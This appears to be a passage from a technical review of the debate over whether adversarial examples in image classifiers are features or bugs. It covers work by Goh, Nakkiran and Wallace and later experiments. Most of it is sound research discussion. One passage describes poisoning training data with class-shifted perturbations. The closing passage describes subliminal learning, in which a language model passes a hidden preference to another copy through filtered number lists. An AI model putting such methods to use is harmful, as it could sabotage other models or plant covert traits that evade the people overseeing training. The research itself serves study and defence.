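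Leakage looks more important when the robust features' 23.5% accuracy is compared with the correct figure for the network, 63.3%, because their share of the network's accuracy is then 37%, rather than about 27% with 88% as the comparison. Both shares overstate leakage, because a classifier that had learned nothing would still score 10%. After subtracting chance from both numbers, the robust features reach about a quarter of the network's accuracy on D_rand (13.5 points out of 53.3). With 88% as the comparison, the share would be about a sixth.

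Even the corrected share is only a rough estimate, because the accuracies of different classifiers are not additive. The images that the linear classifier gets right may not be the ones that the network gets right because of leaked features. Goh's main conclusion does not depend on the comparison figure. He advised caution about D_rand, where robust features could account for a meaningful part of the accuracy, and considered the D_det result better supported.

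### Why 23.5% is a lower bound

Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound, because ten weighted sums of pixels capture very little of what people see in a photograph. Even when trained on correct labels, a linear classifier on raw pixels classifies fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The MIT group's robust ResNet-50 classified 90.83% of them correctly, so its internal features must contain much more robust information. Repeating the test with those features could reveal leakage that the linear ones miss, such as a faint ear that can appear anywhere in the image.

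Goh's ten features came from a model trained on correctly labelled photographs, so his new classifier only had to learn from D_rand which feature went with which label. The MIT group's network, by contrast, had to discover its features from images with apparently random labels. The 23.5% is therefore a bound on the accuracy that leaked features make possible, not on how much accuracy the network actually got from them.

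The MIT group's control version of D_rand, built with a robust model, gave 25.2% accuracy, which provides a rough idea of how much leakage could contribute. The attack in that version changes robust features directly, whereas the attack in the ordinary D_rand changes them only as a by-product. If even direct changes give such low accuracy, leakage probably explains well under half of the 63.3% from the ordinary D_rand. This isn't a strict upper limit, because an attack on a standard network could also change robust features that this particular robust model does not use.

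### The nearest thing to a deeper test

Nobody appears to have published Goh's test on D_rand itself with features from a deep robust network. The closest work is *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), in which Park, Wei and colleagues built a version of D_rand from universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to many different images, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for one image. The dataset used ImageNet photographs in ten classes of equal size, with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. A network trained on it from scratch scored 26.5% on clean images, compared with 78.7% for a network trained on ordinary perturbations of the same size.

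To find out whether leakage could explain the 26.5%, the researchers took the second-to-last layer of several trained networks, kept it fixed, and trained a linear classifier on top of it using the universal-perturbation dataset:

| Source of the fixed features | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 36.9% |
| Standard network, different random start | 35.0% |
| Standard network, different architecture (VGG16) | 26.4% |
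| Robust network | 22.3% |

Park and colleagues concluded that some leakage occurs but cannot account for all of the signal. That seems right, although the margin is small. The robust features scored only about four points below those from the VGG16 network, and their accuracy above chance was about three quarters of that of the network trained from scratch. Ready-made features do have an advantage, since those from a standard network beat training from scratch by ten points in the same table.

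Two further checks support the same conclusion. When the researchers assigned labels by a fixed shift, as in D_det, accuracy fell from 26.5% to at most 19.1%, which is well above chance. They also took a universal perturbation towards "bird" made for a standard network and multiplied it by larger and larger factors. If it had consisted mainly of faint robust features, a robust network should eventually have predicted "bird" too. The perturbation had no effect on the robust network at any strength, although a universal perturbation made specifically for that network did. People could make out something like a bird's head in the amplified pattern, so robust networks do not necessarily use patterns that people partly recognise.

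These results do not settle how much ordinary perturbations leak. A pattern that must work on many images at once carries much less useful signal overall than one made for a single image, so the two kinds of perturbation may well leak different amounts. If robust features also gave about 22% with ordinary perturbations, this would be a small part of 78.7%.

Another comparison in the same study used ordinary perturbations. With the L2 norm, halving epsilon from 6 to 3 raised the accuracy of the D_rand-style network slightly, from 74.5% to 76.6%. In the cat-and-dog example, the leaked correlation equals the size of the shift, so halving the perturbation would halve the leak. If leakage were the main source of accuracy, one would expect accuracy to fall somewhat. The result is only weak evidence against this, because even a very small leak can be enough when there are many training images.

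### The reply and the revised paper

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and called Goh's experiment a clever way of showing that leakage is possible. But they said D_det already controls for leakage, so it does not affect their main thesis. They also pointed to an appendix of their paper, where they measure whether a network trained on D_det relies more on robust or non-robust features.

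The argument from D_det is strong because a leaked trace of a robust feature is far too small to outweigh the misleading shapes in that dataset.

The authors still thought D_rand showed that PGD changes real features of the data and that models can learn from images whose labels make no sense to people. Both claims hold even if robust features leak, but the second becomes less striking. If part of the signal is a faint version of what people see in a cat, the labels look meaningless only because that part is too weak for people to notice.

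Leakage helps a network trained on D_rand, while misleading shapes hold back a network trained on D_det. Non-robust features alone would therefore probably give an accuracy on CIFAR-10 between the 43.7% reached with D_det and the 63.3% reached with D_rand.

In a footnote to the revised paper, Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with a way to quantify leakage and note that leakage yields a small amount of test accuracy on D_rand. They now say that robust features in D_rand can be slightly correlated with the label, and their formal condition requires a correlation of approximately zero. The caption of the results table still describes non-robust features as the only useful ones in both datasets. Some later work repeats this simpler description. In 2026, for example, Crawford and colleagues described D_rand as a dataset in which only non-robust features predict the label.

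The two kinds of feature may also not separate cleanly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features behind adversarial perturbations rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. Its evidence is that a classifier trained on images in which only non-robust features are useful still scores well above chance on test images in which only robust features are useful. A network might, for instance, learn to detect a fragile fragment of an ear's outline and also respond to a clearly visible ear. This would not undermine the D_det result, since an attacker can still reverse the response to the fragment. But it would mean that some non-robust features are faint or partial versions of things people see, rather than separate patterns that only a machine can use.

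## Nakkiran on adversarial examples that carry no features

Goh worried that adversarial perturbations might carry faint traces of things people can see. Nakkiran asked whether they need to carry any features at all. He accepted that standard PGD attacks change patterns that help classify real photographs, as World 2 predicts. But a network can have both World 1's bugs and World 2's fragile features, and he argued that ordinary image classifiers do.

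He supported this with a new kind of attack and a made-up classification task. The attack produces perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the target class. The data in the made-up task, he argued, contain no fragile patterns, yet a network trained on them is very easy to attack.

### Fooling one network and no others

A PGD attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane follows the gradient of the network's loss for "plane". Nakkiran expected this gradient to combine two kinds of direction. One might make the picture slightly bluer, which does correlate with planes because they usually appear against a blue background. The other might mean nothing in photographs but happen to change this particular network's classification. PGD steps along both, so its perturbations would contain features even if the network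 could be fooled without them.

To separate the two parts, he used other networks. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target of the attack, and an ensemble of ten more ResNet-18s that differed from it only in their random starting weights. A pattern that really helps to recognise planes should affect most of these networks, while a quirk of the target network should leave the other ten alone. The attack therefore minimises the sum of two losses:

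L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class)

Here f is the network under attack and f_i is one of the ten others. The first term falls as f becomes more confident that the dog is a plane. The second term stays low only while the ensemble still classifies the image as a dog. The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD.

Nakkiran ran ten steps of each attack, with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 or an L2 epsilon of 2.5, which is five times the size that the MIT group used for D_det. He then trained a fresh ResNet-18, which had played no part in the attack, and measured how often it gave the attacker's target class:

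| Norm and attack | Success against the original network | Success against a fresh network |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, new attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, new attack | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The new attack works almost as well as PGD against the original network but hardly transfers. Its 0.8% transfer rate is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A ResNet-18 misclassifies roughly 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, and if those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.6% of images would be assigned to any particular wrong class. Ten networks are evidently enough to represent most of what ResNet-18s trained on this dataset have in common.

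### Training on the new perturbations

Weak transfer suggests that the perturbations contain few shared features, but Nakkiran also tested this directly. He built D_det with each attack, so that a dog perturbed towards "frog" was labelled "frog", and trained a new network on the result. He scored it on the CIFAR-10 test images against both the true and the shifted labels:

| Norm and attack used to build D_det | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
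|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, new attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, new attack | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Accuracy on the true labels was two to three times chance with PGD, but far below chance with the new attack. The drop occurred because the network had learned to label dog shapes as "frog", as World 1 predicts. The figures also resemble those from the MIT group's control experiment, in which a robust model guided the perturbations.

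### Does the extra term remove features or add them?

The D_det result is imperfect evidence that the perturbations carry no features, because the visible shape in each image competes with the perturbation. A low score on the true labels could mean that the perturbation contains no frog pattern, or that the pattern is too faint to compete with the dog's shape.

The ensemble term may also affect this competition, because it rewards any change that makes the ten networks more confident that the picture shows a dog. It could therefore add fragile dog features to an image that already looks like a dog. All of these features would then be paired with the label "frog", which would make a new network even more likely to learn the shifted labels.

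Nakkiran used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class, and the term's rough effect follows from this. When a network in the ensemble gives "dog" a probability near 100%, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and the term has almost no effect. If a frog pattern then starts to appear and the network gives "dog" 70% and "frog" 30%, the loss pushes the score for "dog" up and the score for "frog" down with equal weight. The term therefore mainly counteracts frog features as they appear, but it can do so partly by strengthening dog features.

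Random labels make it possible to test for the frog features alone. With the random labels of D_rand, extra dog features don't help to predict the label, and the visible shape doesn't compete with the perturbation. If any usable trace of the target class remains, a network trained on such a dataset should score above chance. Crawford and colleagues built this version in 2026 with Nakkiran's loss, alongside a new D_det, and measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10:

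| Labels | Ordinary attack | Non-transferring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in D_rand | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Fixed shift, as in D_det | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The 11.3% accuracy is very near the 10% expected by chance. Random guessing on 10,000 test images would usually give between 9.4% and 10.6%, so a little information about the target class may still leak through, and Crawford and colleagues say such leakage may be hard to remove completely. But the ordinary attack produced accuracy 52 points above chance, and the new one only 1.3 points, so the ensemble term must remove nearly everything a new network could learn about the target class. It may also add features of the original class, which would help explain why Nakkiran's D_det networks did so well on the shifted labels, but his result does not depend on that.

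It seems unlikely that the attack exploited a useful pattern that only the attacked network had found, although a defender of World 2 could suggest this to explain why the attack didn't transfer. Such a pattern would be the only thing in the random-label dataset that predicted the labels, and a new network that learned it would do better than chance on real photographs. The networks in Nakkiran's experiment also shared an architecture and a training set, so it would be surprising if one of them had found enough useful patterns that the others missed for the attack to succeed on 98.6% of images.

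### The MIT group's reply

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that Nakkiran had found adversarial examples based on bugs, but said that this did not contradict their thesis, which requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw the result as support for their explanation of transfer. If attacks transfer because networks share useful features, then a new network should learn nothing useful from perturbations designed not to transfer, which is what Nakkiran found.

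This is a fair point, because the experiment could have come out differently. The authors added that Nakkiran's dataset falls on the trendline in their plot of D_det accuracy against transfer. That is weaker evidence, because the other points on the plot come from different architectures under the same attack, and Nakkiran's networks have near-zero accuracy largely because they learned the misleading shapes.

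Ilyas and colleagues separately answered Nakkiran's suggestion that PGD "leaks" features. They argued that if the leak were small, a network trained on D_det would still rely mostly on the visible shapes. They pointed to Appendix D.6 of their paper, where the network matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones (43.7% against 16.2%).

Nakkiran's own PGD results support only half of this argument. With the L2 attack, his network also did better on the true labels, but by a much smaller margin (33.2% against 27.3%). With the L-infinity attack, it did better on the shifted labels (40.4% against 23.7%). Whether a network trained on D_det prefers fragile patterns over visible shapes therefore depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations and trains the network.

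The settings differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The MIT group used a ResNet-50 and 100 PGD steps at an L2 epsilon of 0.5, whereas Nakkiran used ResNet-18s and ten steps. Both of his epsilons allow larger changes than the MIT group's, so his perturbations were not too small. Perhaps ten coarse steps produce more model-specific noise and less of the target class's pattern than 100 fine ones. Still, 23.7% is more than twice the accuracy of guessing, even though the shapes in the dataset are misleading. The L-infinity result weakens the claim that networks prefer non-robust features but not the claim that such features exist.

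D_det shows that PGD perturbations contain features, but those features may not be what fools the network, since Nakkiran's attack can fool a network without them. A quirk of the network could change its answer, with the frog features present but not responsible. The transfer figures make this unlikely as a general account. More than half of Nakkiran's L-infinity PGD examples, and more than four fifths of the L2 ones, made a fresh network give the target class. Quirks of the original network could not have caused this, so in those cases the shared part of the perturbation was enough to fool a network.

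In an addendum, Nakkiran observed that the same experiment implies a way to sabotage training data. An attacker who perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps its correct label could make the resulting network give shifted answers, 43.7% of the time on the MIT group's figures. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the damage is severe. Perturbations of this kind at 8/255 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 7.25%.

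### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's made-up task is meant to show that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the data contain no non-robust features. He considers the MIT group's definition of a non-robust feature vacuous and doesn't rely on it. He claims that the task has no such features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data.

The task is to tell white images from black ones. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every pixel value is +1) or all black (every value is −1). Nakkiran adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each value and makes 10% of the labels wrong.

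A very simple linear classifier solves this task by averaging all the pixel values and answering "white" if the result is positive. Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so an attacker who can change each value by less than 0.9 cannot make the average negative. The classifier therefore gets the colour right on every image, even under an L-infinity attack of almost 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images for 20 epochs (passes through the data), until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its prediction on almost every test image, although the simple rule withstands perturbations about 90 times as large. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust.

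In his explanation, the network first learns to tell white from black. After that, its only remaining errors are on the mislabelled images. A white image labelled "black" differs from other white images only in its pixel noise, so the network has to respond to that noise to fit the label. This requires a high Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. An attacker can exploit that sensitivity on any image.

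This explanation seems right but incomplete, because fitting the wrong labels doesn't by itself force a network to be so fragile. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, and two white images almost always differ by more than 0.18 in at least one of those values. A classifier could therefore follow the simple rule everywhere except in a tiny region around each wrongly labelled training image. It would match every training label and still withstand attacks of up to about 0.18 on new images. The ResNet-18 failed at 0.01, so its fragility also depends on how it fits the wrong labels.

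Nakkiran concluded from the squares experiment that a network can be fragile even when the data contains no fragile features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but noted that the standard network is robust on this task when there is no label noise or overfitting. They took this as further evidence that a standard architecture and training method don't make a network fragile on every dataset. The two conclusions are compatible, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the fragility of real image classifiers comes from the same cause.

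### Label noise in theory and in practice

Theorists had already described the effect in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018). When a classifier fits a wrongly labelled training example, it also gives the wrong answer in a small region around that example. If any fraction of the labels is wrong, then as the training set grows, such regions eventually appear arbitrarily close to every point in the data.

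In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues ran an experiment very similar to the one with the squares. They took one handwritten "0" and one "1" from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to the two, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the network could not distinguish the wrongly labelled images from the others, so it failed to fit them and remained fairly robust. When the noise was stronger, the network fitted all the labels and became much easier to attack, even though in some cases its error on unaltered test images stayed near zero.

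They also found that most of the adversarial examples lay close to wrongly labelled training images in the network's internal representation. Attacks succeeded less often early in training, when the network had learned the two digits but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. This matches Nakkiran's observation that stopping training early keeps the network robust.

Adversarial training seems to help partly by preventing this kind of fitting. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the full MNIST training set, a normally trained network matched every label. An adversarially trained network missed 997 labels, 994 of them randomised. MNIST has tens of thousands of training images, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the random labels.

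Whether label noise explains fragility in ordinary photographs is much less clear. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that it must cause some fragility if the training set is large enough, whatever the data look like. Suppose that the data lie in a bounded region, that a fraction η of the labels is wrong, and that a classifier fits every training label. Let N be the number of balls needed to cover the region, each with a radius of half the perturbation size. If the number of training examples m satisfies

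m ≥ (8N / η) · log(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can fool the classifier on at least a quarter of the data. The idea of the proof is that, with so many examples, most of the well-populated balls will contain a wrongly labelled one. Every other point in such a ball is then within reach of a wrong answer.

The difficulty is that N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require about 10^784 training images, yet label noise visibly harms robustness with 50,000. They also prove that a much better guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, because for some data there are classifiers that fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. The classifier described above for the squares works the same way, making exceptions only in tiny regions.

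The missing part of the explanation is presumably how neural networks fit noisy labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie along a line in a plane. One classifier predicts the wrong label only in a very short interval around each wrongly labelled point. Another predicts it throughout a T-shaped region, with a narrow stem that touches the line at the wrongly labelled point and a wide bar just above the line. The two classifiers agree on almost all the data, but the bar lies above many correctly labelled points, and a small upward push moves any of them into it. Paleka and Sanyal offer this as an illustration of what networks may do, not as a full explanation. It would account for the squares, where a few wrong labels make nearly every image vulnerable.

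They also found a reason to doubt that label noise matters much for real photographs. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which three annotators had voted on each image's label, leaving about 9% of the labels wrong. A ResNet-34 that fitted all of these labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and an error on such an image makes few test images vulnerable. The squares have the more harmful random errors, at a rate of 10%.

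Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robustness even when trained on the original labels, which contain some mistakes but are much cleaner than this. Sanyal and colleagues also concluded that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. The squares show that overfitting alone can cause fragility, but they probably explain little of the fragility of networks trained on photographs. Nakkiran's attack on CIFAR-10 is more relevant evidence for those networks.

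### Measuring the mix of bugs and features

Nakkiran's attack searches for bugs deliberately, so it cannot show how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked network, but from different random starting weights. They then compared the four networks' average output on the original image with their average output on the adversarial one.

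The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Because this distance depends on how confident the networks are, they divided it by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes involved:

score = distance between ensemble outputs for x and x_adv ÷ typical distance between the two classes

If an attack that turns a dog into a frog has a score of 1, the two images are about as different to the other networks as a real dog and a real frog, so the perturbation has presumably changed features that all the networks use. If the score is close to 0, the perturbation barely affects the other networks, and the attack has exploited a bug in one network.

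For a normally trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps, the shares of successful attacks with low scores were as follows:

| Measure | At 1/255 | At 3/255 | At 5/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
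| Robust accuracy of the network | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Bugs account for a large share of the weakest successful attacks and almost none of the strongest. At 1/255, they account for about a quarter of successful attacks under the strictest cut-off and nearly two thirds under the loosest. The figures also vary with the dataset. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, only 0.4% of successful attacks at 3/255 scored below 0.01, but 34.7% scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, which makes any single percentage somewhat arbitrary.

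Bugs still exist at 8/255, despite the zero in the table. Nakkiran's attack used the same perturbation size and found non-transferring perturbations for nearly every image. The table describes what PGD tends to find, which fits his summary that PGD finds features but bugs are abundant. The table may also exaggerate the role of features in strong attacks, because PGD normally keeps lowering the loss after the network's answer has changed. With a large epsilon, it might fool the network through a bug and then add features of the target class.

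The score is also limited because it treats transfer between similar networks as a sign of a feature. A flaw shared by every ResNet-50 would count as a feature even if it predicted nothing about photographs. Crawford and colleagues therefore checked the score against versions of D_rand and D_det that they made with non-transferring perturbations, which show that low transfer goes with a lack of learnable features.

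They also tested whether adversarial images survive data augmentation. They made test images at 16/255 with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's loss, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the PGD images still produced the target class. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring images made with Nakkiran's loss did, and the network returned to the correct class on 85.7% of them. These bugs work only if the perturbation is placed on the image in exactly the right way, whereas the features in PGD images survive augmentation about as well as natural objects do.

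### Removing bugs without making features robust

This sensitivity suggested a way to reduce the number of bugs. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial images and found that images based on bugs sit in very narrow dips, so a small random change to the image restores a high loss for the target class. Images based on features sit in much wider dips, as natural photographs do.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that discourages narrow dips of a related kind. It resembles adversarial training, but the worst-case change applies to the network's weights w instead of the image:

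minimise over w: E[ max over e of L(w + e, x, y) ]

where e is a small change to the weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust to small perturbations and suggested that it encourages them to learn robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-50 and the same attack:

| Perturbation size | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, SAM | Score below 0.01, standard training | Score below 0.01, SAM |
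|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SAM removed nearly all of the clearest bugs but did not make the fragile features more robust. They tested this by using the ensemble's gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that would change the features enough to fool the network. Its average size was the same after standard training and after SAM, at 0.38 in the L2 norm and 0.013 (a little over 3/255) in the L-infinity norm. After adversarial training it was about four times as large, at 1.61 and 0.051.

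These sizes also help reconcile the 2019 results. The MIT group built D_det with an L2 epsilon of 0.5, which is above the average of 0.38 needed to change features, so its perturbations should contain many features. An attacker restricted to much smaller changes would have to rely more on bugs.

The SAM experiment also comes close to directly testing the MIT group's main prediction, which Engstrom and colleagues repeated in their reply to Nakkiran, that fixing the bugs in a model will not make adversarial examples go away. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 3/255 rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, although very few of the remaining successful attacks were clear bugs. On SVHN, it rose more, from 47.7% to 64.0%, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Even with hardly any bugs left by this measure, an attack at 8/255 still reduced the SVHN network's accuracy to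 8.3%.

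## Wallace on learning from wrongly labelled data

Nakkiran kept the adversarial perturbations but removed their useful patterns. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace of UC Berkeley instead trained networks on unaltered images with wrong labels and found that they could still classify new images correctly. He concluded that the accuracy networks reach when trained on D_rand and D_det is one case of a more general effect, in which a network learns from another network's mistakes.

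### Training only on mistakes

Wallace first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, too few to fit the data. It classified 62.5% of the training images and 63.1% of the test images correctly. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images, replaced each label with the network's prediction, and discarded every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered images, all wrongly labelled. He trained a second ResNet-18 from new random weights on only these images for 50 epochs. It classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

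The first network's mistakes are systematic. The dogs it labels "cat" tend to be in pictures with features it associates with cats, and the cats it labels "dog" tend to be in pictures with features it associates with dogs. The wrong labels in the new training set therefore match these features. A second network that learns the features will classify many ordinary dogs correctly, because pictures of ordinary dogs contain the dog features too. If the wrong labels had been random, the second network should have done worse than guessing, because images of each class would have carried every label except the right one.

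Wallace did not identify the patterns. They are probably crude ones, such as colour and background, because a network learns little else in two epochs. People can see such patterns, and a tiny perturbation would not remove them. The experiment shows that a network can learn from wrong labels, but it gives no evidence about patterns that people cannot see.

### The distillation explanation

Wallace explained the result as a form of distillation. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues describe the common version in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*. A large "teacher" network learns from the available labelled data and then labels a much larger unlabelled set, which is used to train a smaller "student" network. Usually most of the teacher's labels are right. Wallace argued that a student can also learn from wrong labels, because they still carry information about the teacher, and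 a student that learns to reproduce them partly recovers the teacher's features. On this view, D_det is a set of teacher errors that the attacker produced deliberately.

The images can also come from a different task than the teacher's. Wallace trained a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it reached 99.1% accuracy. He then used it to label the training images of FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with the digit it predicted for each. It labelled one dress "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothing images and these labels classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. When Wallace normalised the clothing images with the mean and variance of MNIST, this rose to 94.5%.

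This is probably the most surprising of his results, because the student was never trained on images of digits. A likely explanation is that clothing and digits share simple parts such as straight edges, curves and gaps. The teacher's predictions on clothing would then reveal which combinations of these parts it associates with each digit.

Wallace called the student functionally similar to the teacher, but he measured only its accuracy. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* cites a finding by Stanton and colleagues that a student can be accurate without matching its teacher closely. The two networks scored 99.1% and 91.04% on the same digits, and any two classifiers with those scores must agree on at least 90.14% of the digits, however they learned. On CIFAR-10, where the scores were 63.1% and 49.7%, the two networks might both have been right on as few as 12.8% of the images.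 Wallace did not report how often the student repeats the teacher's mistakes on new images, which would be more informative than accuracy.

He also concluded that learning does not require the perturbations in the MIT group's experiments. This is true of learning from errors in general, but D_det could not work without them. Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment leaves the photographs unchanged and takes its labels from the teacher, whereas in D_det a fixed rule sets the labels and the attack alters the photographs until the teacher's answers match. Without the perturbations, D_det's labels would contain no information about any network, and a student would learn only the shifted labels, much as in the MIT group's control with a robust model.

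The perturbation also lets D_det provide evidence about fragile patterns, because all the information from the teacher has to fit into a change with an L2 norm of at most 0.5. Wallace's photographs have no such limit, so his student models could learn from anything in the picture.

### Random labels on a plane

Wallace's other experiment is harder to reconcile with the MIT group's account. He placed 32 points at random in a square with sides of length 1 and gave each of them one of two labels at random. A small network learned all 32 labels. He then made adversarial examples by moving points by at most 0.12 in either coordinate so that the network's answer changed from right to wrong. He labelled the moved points with these wrong answers and trained a second network on them. The second network gave the correct label for 23 of the 32 original points, and its decision boundary loosely matched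 the first network's.

Because the labels are random, a point's position doesn't help predict the label of a new point. The data therefore contain no useful features in the MIT group's sense, robust or non-robust, yet the student still learned something from the adversarial examples. Random guessing would get 23 or more of the 32 labels right only about 1% of the time. Chance is also a high baseline here, because each moved point lies close to an original point with the opposite label, so a student that gave nearby points the same label might do worse.

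However, this was a single run with very few points, and the perturbations were large for such a small set. With 32 points spread at random over the square, an average of about 1.6 other points lie within the distance that the attacker may move each point. A moved point can easily land next to an original point whose true label matches its new one, and the student may classify that original point correctly just because the two are close. This is much less likely with photographs, since an adversarial image normally stays far closer to its original than to any other picture.

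The choice of test points matters more. Wallace tested the student on the same 32 points that the teacher had memorised. On new points with new random labels, both networks would be right about half the time. The experiment shows that adversarial examples can pass on what a teacher has memorised, but memorisation cannot explain the accuracy of the MIT group's students, because the group tested them on photographs that the attacked classifier had not seen in training.

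In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) studied the same kind of leak on a larger scale, though without adversarial examples. They trained teachers to memorise random labels, then trained a student on a teacher's outputs for some of the data and tested it on the rest. The outputs were soft labels, which give a probability for every class instead of a single answer. In an example with points on a plane and three classes, a student trained on soft labels for 60% of the points got about 50% of the held-out labels right. A student trained on the original labels got about 30%.

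The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier with d weights and two classes. Each numerical output gives the student one equation about the teacher's weights, so d outputs are enough to determine them all. The teacher can memorise random labels for up to about 2d examples. Suppose it memorises 1.5d labels and the student is given its outputs for 80% of those examples. The student then has 1.2d equations, more than the d it needs to reconstruct the teacher and get every held-out label right.

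Some networks with one hidden layer also leaked everything. GPT-2, an older language model, memorised a random class for each of 6,000 sequences of random numbers, and leaked a large part of this information but not all of it. A student trained on its outputs for 80% of the sequences classified 65.2% of the held-out ones correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes.

These leaks depended on soft labels, and the information about the teacher disappeared as Behrens and Zdeborová made the labels more like single answers. Wallace's 32-point experiment used single answers and still worked. This may be because all his moved points lay within 0.12 of the teacher's boundary, so their positions roughly showed where it ran.

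### The MIT group's reply

Engstrom and colleagues distinguished distillation that gives the student weights like the teacher's from what they called feature distillation, in which the student comes to use the same features. They pointed out that networks with different architectures had also learned from their D_det images. A VGG-16 cannot copy the weights of a ResNet-50, so only feature distillation was possible, and they said that this was exactly their own hypothesis. As in their World 1 argument, copying only the teacher's quirks would not have helped the student classify new photographs. Wallace had also written that the student recovers the teacher's features, so the two sides agreed about the mechanism.

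The authors then interpreted his CIFAR-10 experiment in the same way. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on a green background "frog". A student network trained on this label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs because many frogs do appear against green. They compared this to ordinary training, where a network learns features from labels that people supply.

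They also considered a more sceptical possibility, that a student trained on enough of a model's answers will reproduce the model whatever features it uses. Their argument against this relies on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, this is roughly the number of input variables. For deep networks, it exceeds the size of the training set, so a student could match all the teacher's answers on that set and still behave differently on other images. They added that Milli and colleagues had been unable to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. The authors presented these points as a response to an analogy with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, but Wallace's published comment contains no such analogy.

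The VC argument shows that a student can match the teacher's answers without becoming like the teacher. It is a poor guide to what happens in practice, because training tends to find some solutions much more readily than others. In Wallace's clothing experiment, for example, the student could have fitted the clothing labels in countless ways that would be useless for reading digits, but it learned one that classified 91.04% of digits correctly.

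Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are better evidence for the authors' position. Nearly all the labels in that dataset are the teacher's own answers. If such labels were enough for distillation, a student should learn as much from this dataset as from ordinary PGD examples, but Nakkiran's student did far worse on the true labels. Misleading shapes cannot fully explain this result, because the student in the 2026 version with random labels also scored close to chance.

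Engstrom and colleagues therefore seem right that distillation alone does not explain D_det. A teacher's labels help a student only if the images contain something the student can learn to connect with those labels.

### When a student copies weights

Wallace had not claimed that students copy their teachers' weights, so the authors' point about different architectures may have seemed unnecessary in 2019, but later research has made it more important. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a language model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any response that contains something other than numbers and train another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its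 favourite animal, this copy outputs "cat" much more often than it did before the training.

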